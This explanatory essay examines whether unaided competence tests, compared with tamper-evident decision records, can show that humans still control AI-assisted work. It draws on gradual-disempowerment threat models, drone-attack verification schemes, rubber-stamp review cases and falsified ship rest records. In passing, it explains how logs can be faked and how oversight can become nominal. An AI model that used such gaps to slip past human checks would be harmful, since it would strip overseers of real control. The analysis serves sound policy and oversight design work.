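# Testing Human Competence as Evidence That People Can Still Do the Work Without AI

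## What a competence test would be asked to prove

In a competence test, people do part of their job in front of an examiner, who passes or fails them against a stated standard. Pilots, nuclear reactor operators and ships' officers take such tests throughout their careers, because the public wants to know that they can cope when equipment fails. A newer idea is to test people with the AI switched off. If a company or a government promises to keep people in charge of certain work, such a test could show whether they can still do it.

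### The worry about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to AI catastrophe than the sudden takeover in many accounts. Its premise is that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can stray far from what those people will tolerate. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and voting and consumer choice lose influence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps humans in a job that AI does better loses business to a firm that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states.

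*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent loss more strictly. People must lose their influence over consequential decisions and also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover of control is enough. Human skill bears on the second condition because a grid company has a way to regain control if its staff can still run the grid. If they have forgotten how, regaining control would be slow and expensive at best.

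Staff can lose that skill without anyone deciding they should. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes the problem that people stay competent to supervise a system by practising the work, which the AI now does. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake was available. Those studies are more about misplaced trust than lost skill, which the article treats as separate problems that make each other worse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that each handover can make sense given who does the task better today, but successive handovers widen the gap in ability on which later decisions are based.

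*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This objection matters more for how likely people are to end up disempowered than for whether to test their present skill, which would be worth doing even if the decline stopped halfway. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. That is a reason to test skill at regular intervals rather than wait for an obvious failure.

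### Limits, and why rivals would want to check them

One response is a delegation limit, a rule that caps how much decision-making a firm or state may hand to AI. Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures of this kind, including limits on how autonomously AI may act, but treat them as stopgaps. Such limits work only if they are widely adopted, and firms have an incentive to get around them because they give up some of the value that AI could produce.

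The difficulty is sharper between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a government may refuse to restrain its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage. This distrust creates interest in verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification as any tool or procedure that makes one side more confident that the other is keeping to the rules, usually by catching breaches.

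The United States and China have so far made their promises without any such tools. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. A country that would keep humans in control of its warheads anyway has little need to inspect its rival first.

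In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi went further. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving advanced AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Keeping such a broad promise could slow a country down in a war, which makes the promise much harder to take on trust.

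### Two claims about the same control room

An inspector checking a delegation limit could investigate whether a human made a particular decision, which is a claim about the past, or whether a given group of people can do a task without AI, which is a claim about present ability. These are different claims, as a power-grid control room shows, though people often treat them as the same.

Operators in such a room match electricity supply to demand, watch for overloaded lines and, in an emergency, decide which customers to cut off. AI is coming to these rooms. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a generative AI model for the grid and an AI alarm tool, and the intended uses include real-time guidance for operators. Suppose a transmission line fails on a hot afternoon, the AI recommends cutting power to one district, and the operator on shift gives the order.

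The inspector checks the claim about the past by asking for the decision record, meaning the log, signature or recording that the company offers as proof that a particular human made the decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a regular exercise based on such requests, called a "proof drill". A team takes one recent case and has a limited time to assemble a file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. The file holds the time-stamped input, the AI's output, the action that followed and any human edits. It also identifies the system's version and settings at the time, the sources that shaped the outcome, and the person responsible for review. Failure to produce the file in time points to a gap in the company's controls, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

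Cryptographic signatures can make a file like this hard to alter afterwards. But the file can be flawless even if the operator accepted the recommendation in two seconds and could never have reached it alone.

To test the claim about present ability, the inspector puts the operators in a simulator, turns off the AI, makes a line fail and watches what they do. This requires no file on that afternoon. Such a test is a demonstration, in which a person or team performs a task in front of an examiner, under set conditions and against a stated standard. The operators work unaided, which means without the AI or automation specified in the test rules. They keep their telephones, ordinary displays and printed procedures if the rules allow them. An agreement could include a competence clause, which requires named groups of staff to pass unaided tests at set intervals.

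A crew that does well in a test has shown that it can do the job, but not that it does the job on a normal working day. The AI might make every real decision between one test and the next. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* separates three quantities that people tend to conflate when they talk about "human control": what a person can do, how far that person depends on AI, and how much work the person hands over to it. A competence test measures the first.

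Electricity regulation in North America already mixes the two claims. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. One of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time control positions with operators who have "demonstrated minimum competency" in subjects such as emergency operations and voltage control. This requirement seems to be about ability, but the evidence the organisations must keep is paperwork: a list of positions, a list of the operators who fill them, each operator's certificate or certificate number, and the schedules or logs that show who was on shift. An auditor can use these records to confirm that a certified operator was on shift.

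Whether the certificate shows that that person could run the desk unaided this month depends on what operators must do to earn and renew it. They first pass an exam, and the certificate then lasts three years, according to *Everything You Need to Know About the NERC Certification Exam*, by the training company HSI. They renew it by completing hours of approved training. At least 30 of those hours must involve simulation, such as emergency drills or practice on a training simulator, which is useful but is not a test that someone can fail.

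### The main forms of test

A written licensing exam checks whether a candidate knows the rules and principles of a job, usually before they start it. A checkride is a practical flying test in which a pilot performs set tasks and an examiner decides whether they pass. In a recurrent simulator check, licence holders return at fixed intervals to handle failures that would be too dangerous to stage for real.

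A full-team exercise tests whether a whole crew, or several organisations at once, can work together. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, for example, requires each reliability coordinator, a body that oversees a wide area of the grid, to run two drills or simulations a year on restoring the system. Companies that run transmission lines and power stations take part. A proficiency test for laboratories is run remotely. The organiser sends out samples without revealing their contents and scores each laboratory on what it identifies. The organiser therefore doesn't have to visit the laboratory, but also doesn't see who did the work.

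What a competence test needs to prove depends on whether the agreement makes a promise about people or about institutions. Ten operators who each pass a simulator check may still fail to restart a grid together after a blackout, because the restart depends on telephone calls to power stations that none of the operators control.

Specialists judge any such test on its validity, which is whether it measures the skill the job needs, and its reliability, which here mainly means whether another examiner would give the same result. It is hard to make a test both highly valid and highly reliable. Every marker gives a multiple-choice paper the same score, but a candidate can know the restart procedure by heart and still freeze when forty alarms sound at once. A simulator session is closer to the job, but two examiners may well disagree about whether a slow, hesitant recovery was good enough.

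AI complicates validity further. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* constructs a case in which two histories of learning leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68%, but with different abilities to handle the cases the AI gets wrong. This difference is large enough to reverse the choice of how people and AI should divide the work next, yet a test that reported only overall accuracy would miss it. Getting those cases right may be the most important skill for someone who supervises an AI, while overall accuracy is probably the better measure for a crew that has to carry on without one. The examiner has to know which of these was promised in the agreement.

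### Four questions for judging the evidence

Decision records and demonstrations are both evidence. To compare them, it helps to ask how easily someone can fake the evidence, whether an inspector can repeat it, whether an outsider can judge it, and what secrets it exposes.

A demonstration is harder to fake than logs. The party under inspection usually keeps the logs, and software can write an entry that names a human as easily as a human can. In a demonstration, that party has to produce people who perform in front of a witness. It can still coach them on a leaked scenario or secretly help them during the test, so the advantage depends on how well the examiners control the test.

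The demonstration has a clearer advantage in that it can be repeated. A decision happens only once, so an inspector can reread the file on the hot afternoon but can't rerun the afternoon itself. With a simulator, the inspector can test a different crew on a different fault the next day.

How well an outsider can judge depends on the work. A foreign grid engineer can see whether a crew has restored power, but needs to know far more about the other side's software to tell whether a log is genuine. An intelligence analyst's assessment has no such visible result, so an outside examiner might find the demonstration as hard to judge as the record.

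A decision file can contain secrets, such as customers' data and the AI system's instructions. The Regulatory Review suggests controlled access, redaction or structured summaries, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. A test can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by using invented data, but it also shows how fast a crew reacts and where it is weak, which an army would want to hide from a rival.

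There is also a practical argument for demonstrations. Scher and Thiergart find that many of the ideal technical means of verifying AI agreements are not yet feasible, and that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. Watching a crew work is a similar kind of access and needs no new technology.

### The 72-hour proposal

A 2026 proposal puts a number on the claim about ability. Any institution that relies on AI would have to show that it could run without AI for 72 hours, under stress, this week. (This figure is unrelated to the 72 hours that The Regulatory Review offers as a starting point for how long a firm might have to assemble its file on a past decision.) The proposal calls for testing this ability within agreed margins of error. Possible measures include the time a crew needs to reach safe manual control, its error rate without AI,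 and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill with the AI off.

The central distinction is between real and fake fallback. An institution with real fallback has written down what must trigger a return to human control, and its staff know who can shut the AI off. They have practised switching to manual work, and the leadership has watched teams keep the system within safety limits without AI. Fallback is fake when it is listed in a risk register on the assumption that "we'll just switch to manual", but no one has tried it. Corporate Compliance Insights makes a similar point about banks. A bank's kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing AI system because critical business would stop with it.

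The proposal uses a petrochemical plant as an example. With the AI off, operators lose its recommended settings, its sorting of alarms and its maintenance forecasts. They keep the control-system screens, hard-wired alarms, emergency stops, diagrams and written procedures. The automatic shutdown systems don't rely on the AI and stay armed throughout, so the plant can reach a safe state whatever the crew does. It is uncertain whether the crew can keep the plant running. One suggested target is to have the unit stable within 30 minutes.

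A scenario shows how a crew might miss that target. An AI has helped to run a distillation column for three years when its recommendations turn aggressive and the column starts to oscillate. The crew switches the AI off, expecting to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes. It could take much longer, and one junior operator realises that they have never run the column without the AI and have only seen it done in training slides.

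All of this is hypothetical, as the proposal acknowledges. No plant ran the exercise, no field data support it, and the expectation that crews would do worse than they think is based on analogy with aviation and other automated work. The proposal also does not base the 72-hour figure on any study of how long real outages last.

Others have made similar proposals. The World Economic Forum article calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override an AI system, and for structured practice without it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, labels some tasks "AI-restricted", meaning that people must do them alone, partly to maintain their competence. *UK financial firms might have to prove their AI oversight competency* (Gerace, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is considering whether to make firms prove the competency of staff who oversee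 AI. These ideas are mostly meant for an organisation that wants to check itself, or for a regulator with power over it. A rival has no such power and doesn't trust the organisation to test itself. In the 72-hour proposal, the plant's own leadership watches the drill, but a competitor or a foreign government would want to send its own examiner and choose the crew.

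## Checking claims about who made a decision

A rival that can't send an examiner could ask for decision records instead. Arms-control researchers have designed a system that would make such records much harder to fake than ordinary logs. They designed it for weapons that people operate remotely, where compliance with a treaty could depend on whether the operator or the software chose the target.

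### A sealed record of each attack

A ban on autonomous weapons would stop machines from choosing and attacking targets by themselves, but it could still allow drones that a person fires by remote control. The same drone can often do both, depending on its software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that inspectors have almost no chance of verifying that a drone has no autonomous option, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that an army could let inspectors read the code and upload another version soon afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking after each attack whether a person controlled it.

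The recording starts at the operator's console. It includes the video and other data that the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console received. It also includes codes that identify the operator and the commander responsible for the attack. These codes might be stored in physical keys, which the two must look after at all times and without which the weapon won't work. The state keeps the part of the recording up to and including the commands to select and attack the target.

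A computer then calculates a hash of that recording, which is a short string of characters that identifies it. If anyone later changes a single bit of the recording, it will no longer match the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. A device at the console stores the hash along with the time of the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike with a black box, anyone can examine its hardware and software.

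A second glass box sits on the weapon. It detects when the weapon launches a missile or fires a gun, records the time and stores a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time stamp over the communications link, and the weapon's glass box stores those too. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically to check the boxes and download their contents. Someone who stole the treaty body's whole database would learn nothing of military use.

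Later, the treaty body asks the state for the original recording of an attack. Altmann suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the information no longer affects the fighting. The treaty body recalculates the hash and compares it with the one it already holds. If they match, nobody has altered the recording since the glass box sealed it. The treaty body can pick attacks at random or ask about one that looks suspicious. Random selection means a state has to keep good records of every attack, because it can't predict which ones it will have to hand over.

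A command can cause a launch only if it comes first. If the console's glass box records the command at 14:02:05 and the weapon's glass box records the launch at 14:02:07, the command could have caused the launch. If the times are reversed, the weapon fired first and someone pressed the button afterwards, perhaps to create a record. The console's hash in the weapon's glass box also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console, which makes it harder to pair an autonomous attack with a recording from somewhere else.

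A command that came before a launch didn't necessarily cause it, since software could have been about to fire anyway. Comparing their times also requires two accurate clocks. An army that could shift one clock by a few seconds could make a late button press look early, so inspectors would need to test the clocks as well as the seals.

The scheme is cheap by military standards. Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so they would mainly need to add the hash software and the glass boxes. But the scheme is still only a design, and Altmann calls for development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need separate rules, because inspectors can't download anything from them afterwards. Such a weapon could send its data to the control station just before it strikes.

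### Evidence that needs no cooperation

A state that wants to cheat could leave the glass boxes off some of its weapons. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) looks at evidence that outsiders could collect without that state's help. For example, suitable sensors might detect a drone responding to events much faster than a person could. But fast reactions aren't always a breach, because Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles, where people are too slow to respond.

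The number of drones can also be informative. Hundreds of drones that change course together in response to events are unlikely to each have a human operator. A large group that follows a GPS route is weaker evidence, because someone could have programmed the route in advance. For swarms that split into many independent groups, Altmann suggests that inspectors could ask whether the state had enough operators to control them all.

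Investigators can also take apart lost drones, of which Russia and Ukraine both leave a great many. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video. If it has no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A chip designed for AI doesn't prove autonomy, because a drone under human control might use one to process images or guide its final approach. Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that the drone can't operate autonomously. That inference seems weaker, since the same article mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets.

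Military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones because they may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and because investigators may have no known example to compare them with. So Kallenborn presents forensics as a source of clues to combine with other information, such as intercepted orders.

This kind of evidence is more useful for exposing false claims of human control than for confirming true ones. If a drone had no receiver, nobody was operating it remotely, but the presence of a receiver doesn't prove that somebody was. In office work, the equivalent of reaction speed is the time between an AI's recommendation and a person's approval. An approval after one second is suspicious, but a delay of a minute doesn't show that the person spent it considering the recommendation.

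### What a genuine record leaves open

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. An operator could lend someone their key, and a video of hands on a console doesn't show whose hands they are. The scheme makes such deception harder because the state would have to fake several matching pieces of evidence at the time of the attack. A hash can't reveal that a video was staged, because it only shows whether the recording has changed since the hash was made.

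If the system works perfectly, the treaty body has good evidence that a person pressed the button, that the weapon fired afterwards and that nobody has altered the data since. But it still doesn't know whether the person understood the situation or could have refused to fire.

Under the two researchers' proposed standard, the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from non-combatants without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. They criticise the US Defense Department's definition of target selection because it leaves unclear what the operator has to do. They ask, for example, whether the operator can just say "Go" if the system presents only one possible target.

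A detailed recording helps enforce this standard up to a point, because it shows investigators what was on the screen and for how long. If the operator saw nothing but a red box marked "hostile" for two seconds, they had no basis for an independent judgement. An operator who had two minutes of clear video could have made one, but the recording doesn't show whether they did.

Evidence of past refusals would help show whether the operator could have said no. An operator who rejects one recommendation in twenty evidently can. If an operator has never rejected any, inspectors can't tell from the approvals alone whether the operator is afraid to, isn't paying attention, or works with a system that has been right every time.

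### Human review in name only

European courts have faced the same problem in disputes about jobs and loans. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. This right doesn't apply if a person really takes part in the decision, so courts have to judge whether someone did.

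In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". No one had heard the drivers' side, and the court could not point to any case in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent.

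Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes in its account of the appeal that the lower court had accepted Uber's argument about human involvement. Two courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, even though both had legal powers that a foreign inspector would lack. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. A government is unlikely to give a rival that kind of information.

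A regulator's task is easier when nobody reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivations over suspected fraud and low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French data regulator, which cooperated in the case. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber will appeal and that the company says its policies include human reviews.

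Adding a person at the end of a process doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for lenders, who use them to decide whether to grant a loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The best-known example of hurried review comes from American health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections. Cigna disputed the account and said the system helped speed up payments for routine procedures.

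Here the company's own records revealed the problem because they included the time spent on each case. Inspectors should ask for such data, but it would be less useful once staff knew that someone was checking it. If the rules required 30 seconds per case, a reviewer could leave each case open for 30 seconds without reviewing it.

An experiment can measure rubber-stamping more directly by giving people wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right less than half the time. A hospital's log would have listed a qualified doctor for each reading, without showing how much the suggestion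 had influenced the result.

The researchers could measure this because they knew the correct answers and chose when to give bad advice. An inspector could do something similar by slipping false recommendations into a firm's normal work, but that would test the staff rather than check their records. Metikoš (2023) explains that European guidance on automated decisions requires a reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. A log can contain the reviewer's job title and powers, but an inspector would need other evidence of competence.

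### Seafarers' records of rest

In merchant shipping, thousands of people have to record their own compliance with rules on rest. The STCW convention, which sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, with some exceptions. Ships keep records of each seafarer's rest, and inspectors look at them during port state control, the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit.

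From September to November 2022, port inspectors ran a special campaign on STCW in the region of the Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities that coordinate their inspections. Paris MoU's *Report of the 2022 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on STCW* covers 4,112 inspections for which they filled in a questionnaire. Records of rest hours indicated compliance in 3,904 cases and non-compliance in 186, a pass rate of 95.5%, which was the lowest for any of the ten questions.

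Australia ran its own campaign on rest hours that May and June. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) published the questions before the campaign began, according to its *Hours of Work and Rest*. AMSA (2022) reported general compliance and found no rest-hour deficiencies in most inspections.

Seafarers described a very different situation in the same year. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth*, analysed 6,304 responses to an anonymous online survey by the World Maritime University. Among those who answered the relevant question, 88.3% said they had possibly exceeded the limits on working time at least once a month. Only 31.6% said they never adjusted their records after exceeding the limits, and 64.3% said they sometimes did. Most of the remaining 4.1% said someone else, such as a superior, adjusted the records.

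Both figures can be accurate. The inspectors' question was whether the *records* showed compliance, and crews adjust the records so that they do. In the survey, 80.2% agreed that people usually made adjustments to avoid findings during an inspection, and 75% agreed that they did so to avoid trouble with the company. Almost half said that when they reported a breach, the company told the ship to change the record.

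Record-keeping software may make this easier. Three quarters of the respondents used it, and nearly all of those said it gave a warning when someone exceeded the limits. Bhatia and colleagues argue that such warnings help crews find and correct the entries that would cause trouble. The name on a record isn't always reliable either. Of the respondents, 62.7% had seen a crew member fill in records for others, and 40.5% said they sometimes did so themselves.

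#### How far to trust the survey

The respondents were volunteers, which is a serious limitation. Shipping organisations, unions and news sites promoted the survey, and seafarers who were angry about their hours may have been more likely to take part. Officers made up 76.1% of respondents, although they are probably less than half of all seafarers. The researchers stress that their sample was more than 16 times the recommended size, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer.

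Many respondents also skipped questions, so the 88.3% is a share of 4,846 answers and the 31.6% is a share of 4,777. If everyone who skipped the first question had kept within the limits, the share who exceeded them would fall to about 68% of the 6,304 respondents. If everyone who skipped the second had never adjusted a record, about 49% would still have adjusted one. These estimates don't account for seafarers who never opened the survey.

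Bhatia and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in which 37.3% of British seafarers and 31% of Latvian junior deck officers said they never under-recorded their hours. They list accident investigations that found false records as well. The crew of the *Priscilla*, a cargo ship that ran aground, had falsified records to make auditors believe that an extra lookout was on duty at night. The survey's exact percentages may not hold for all seafarers, but it would be hard to argue that false records are rare.

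The port inspections and the survey are only loosely comparable because they counted different things. An inspector gave one answer for a whole ship on one visit, while the survey asked individuals about a typical month. If inspectors had perfect information, this difference should have made the ships look worse than the individuals, since one crew member's breach could fail a ship. In practice, inspectors might check only some records or overlook a small breach. *The Fatigue Blind Spot* (Hegamin-Younger, 2026) describes the survey respondents as working on "those same vessels" that the inspectors checked, but the survey was anonymous and recruited seafarers worldwide, so nobody can match the two groups.

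#### Why inspectors missed the false records

*Guidelines for Concentrated Inspection Campaign on STCW 2022* (2022) told the inspectors to look for false entries by comparing rest records with other documents, including the deck, engine and radio logbooks. For example, if a logbook shows a seafarer at an emergency drill at 3 p.m., the rest record shouldn't show that person resting at that time.

Port inspectors seem to cross-check records less often than the guidelines intend. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *Context matters*, interviewed inspectors in 55 sessions and found that initial inspections were mostly a simple look at documents, with little cross-checking. The inspectors were short of time and felt pressure to prioritize technical faults. They also said that seafarers were skilled at making their records agree. Lloyd's List's *PSC records show most seafarers are well rested.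 Seafarers say otherwise* likewise reports that inspections are too short for cross-checking.

Closer attention may turn up more problems. The Paris MoU recorded 182 deficiencies in rest records during the campaign, compared with 22 in the same months of 2021. The pandemic probably explains some of that increase, because many Paris MoU members weren't inspecting at full capacity in 2021.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would prevent some of this cheating because it records each event as it happens and gives an outside body a hash of the record before anyone knows which cases that body will examine. Seafarers, by contrast, can often change their entries until the inspector arrives. Bhatia and colleagues list tamper-proof monitoring as a possible remedy and say the trucking industry has shown that this culture can change.

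But better records wouldn't remove the reason for the cheating. In the survey, 87.6% of respondents said there was an imbalance between the work and the number of crew available to do it. Seafarers ranked realistic crewing levels first among long-term remedies, and tamper-proof records lower. Limits on AI could create a similar problem. If a company leaves two people to review thousands of AI recommendations a day, they can only keep up by approving most of them without much thought, and a secure log will accurately record those approvals.

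Rest rules are meant to prevent fatigue, but even an accurate record of rest hours may not show whether they do. Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* (2025) reports that fatigue among cargo crews had risen since surveys in 2011 and 2016, despite better monitoring of rest hours. Seafarers blamed noise, the ship's movement and their pattern of work as well as long hours. Someone can spend ten hours off duty and still be too tired to keep watch. Similarly, an operator can look at a screen for two minutes without understanding it.

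### Past breaches and present ability

The 2022 campaign penalized past breaches differently from a present lack of ability. The guidelines did not suggest detaining a ship for a failure on rest records. The Paris MoU explains that the breach lay in the past, so keeping the ship in port couldn't effectively put it right. A ship could be detained if new crew members didn't know their duties, which makes sense because it can train them before it leaves.

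Inspectors didn't always follow the guidance's distinction, and the Paris MoU's breakdown of deficiencies lists nine problems with rest records as grounds for detention. Still, the reasoning applies to delegation limits. If inspectors discover that an AI made last month's decisions, they can penalise the company but can't have a human make those decisions again, whereas if they discover that the staff can't do the work today, they can require training and retest them.

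Inspectors found new crew members familiar with their duties in 97.7% of the cases they scored, and detained nine ships over this question. But the guidelines contained no task for the newcomers to perform and no standard for a pass, so these results don't show that the campaign's checks of ability worked better than its checks of records. Inspectors had to verify that the company had given the master written instructions on training new crew, that an experienced crew member was responsible for passing on essential information, and that newcomers had got to know the equipment and emergency procedures within "a reasonable period of time".

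The training material left much to the inspector's judgement. One slide in *2022 Concentrated Inspection Campaign on STCW questions 6-10* includes the question of how long a reasonable period is, but gives no answer. The member authorities' *FAQs on the upcoming Concentrated Inspection Campaign on STCW* say that ships should have documents showing that they have familiarised new crew, and warn that these may be in a language the inspector doesn't understand. An inspector could therefore answer a question about ability largely by looking at more paperwork.

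Hegamin-Younger offers a possible reason why inspectors rely on documents. In more than 226,000 inspections across three regions over five years, port inspectors issued 1,414 citations under the labour convention's rules on rest hours, but only 44 under the STCW chapter on watchkeeping and fitness for duty. Hegamin-Younger explains the gap by noting that an inspector can issue the first kind after reading a document, but needs observable evidence and personal judgement to issue the second. The two sets of rules overlap but aren't identical, so the numbers don't prove this explanation.

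The shipping industry also knew about the 2022 campaign well in advance, and the Paris MoU gives this as a reason for caution about the high scores. Operators could have prepared their newest crew members along with their files. Port states have some legal power to make foreign crews carry out drills, but the campaign's guidelines didn't require inspectors to ask a new engineer to start the emergency fire pump.

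## Choosing the tasks and setting the pass mark

Starting an emergency fire pump is a test only if someone has written down what counts as success. The engineer might have to start the pump alone, with the main power off, and get water out of a hose on deck within five minutes. If the limit were ten minutes, or a colleague could help, more engineers would pass. An agreement on AI would need this kind of detail for every job it covers. Otherwise, each side could test its people on whatever they do best.

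### From a job to a list of tasks

Test designers start with a task analysis, which breaks a job down into tasks. For a grid control room, the list could run to hundreds of entries, from logging a telephone call to restarting the grid after a blackout. Nobody can test all of them, so experts rate each task, typically on how much harm a failure would do and how often the task comes up. A task can rate high on one and low on the other. Operators balance supply and demand all day, but many will never restart a dead grid outside a simulator.

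People who still do a task by hand every day get plenty of practice, so a test for lost skill should concentrate on tasks that the AI has largely taken over and that would do serious harm if they went wrong.

The US exam for nuclear reactor operators shows how a regulator can write this process into law. Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations sets the rules for the exam's written part and operating test, and requires their content to come partly from a "systematic analysis of licensed operator duties". It lists 13 areas for the operating test, such as responding to alarms and working as part of the control-room team, and each candidate is tested on a representative sample of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also publishes catalogues of the knowledge and abilities the job needs, with importance ratings from 1 to 5. Exam writers normally leave out anything rated below 2.5.

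The detailed instructions are in a manual, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021). Revision 12 (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) was the newest version listed on the NRC's page for the manual when the agency last reviewed that page in April 2025. Companies that run reactors may write their own exams, but the NRC must judge those exams against the same manual. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, specifies the version in effect six months before the exam date. This gives everyone time to prepare and prevents either side from changing the standard at the last minute.

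The rules are about to change. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 55 among the regulations that one of its planned rules would amend. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version. An international agreement that referred only to "the US operator exam" would therefore change whenever the US changed the exam, so naming a dated edition would be safer.

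### Conditions and tolerances

American pilot standards are more precise about what a candidate has to achieve. In a steep turn, the pilot banks the aircraft sharply and flies a full circle without gaining or losing height. CFI Notebook's *commercial pilot airplane steep turns lesson plan* reproduces the standard for a commercial licence. The pilot sets the recommended speed, rolls into a 360° turn at a bank of about 50°, and then repeats the turn in the other direction. Throughout, the pilot has to keep within these tolerances:

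| Quantity | Allowed error |
|---|---|
| Altitude | ±100 feet from the entry altitude |
| Airspeed | ±10 knots |
| Bank angle | ±5° |
| Heading at the end of the turn | ±10° from the entry heading |

The test for a private licence uses a bank of 45°, according to *Technique*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA. Transport Canada's *Flight Training* sets out a similar exercise, in which the candidate turns through 180° and immediately reverses, with the same tolerances for altitude and airspeed. It describes the exercise under three headings: the aim, what the examiner will ask for, and the performance criteria. That format would suit a competence clause because a foreign examiner can see what the candidate has to do and how well.

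Tolerances make it easier for two examiners to agree, though they leave room for judgement. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's standards, a candidate can fail for consistently exceeding the tolerances or for not correcting promptly after exceeding them. A pilot who drifts 120 feet high for a moment and corrects at once can still pass. Examiners may disagree about what "promptly" means.

A steep turn is also a substitute for the skill that matters. Airline passengers are unlikely ever to experience a 50° bank, but examiners use the manoeuvre because it requires the pilot to control the aircraft precisely while watching both the instruments and the view outside. Someone has to show that performance on such a substitute reflects performance in the real job.

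Much of a reactor operator's work consists of carrying out steps rather than holding quantities steady. In one part of the operating test, the examiner describes the state of the plant, gives the candidate a cue to begin, and follows a script that marks some steps as critical. A candidate who misses a critical step hasn't completed the task, however well they did the rest. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) explains that the agency has changed the grading of errors in the operating test to better reflect their importance for safety.

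For desk jobs, the pass mark needs to limit both missed errors and false alarms. A test for loan officers who supervise an AI could give them 20 files, five of which contain a planted serious error. To pass, they would have to find at least four of the errors within an hour and reject no more than two of the other 15 files. Without the limit on false alarms, a candidate could pass by rejecting every file.

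### Writing down what "unaided" means

The steps in the commercial steep-turn standard don't mention the autopilot. Ruling it out is hardly necessary, because a typical light aircraft's autopilot won't bank anywhere near 50°. But AI may be able to do every task in the test, so the rules have to specify which AI tools must be switched off.

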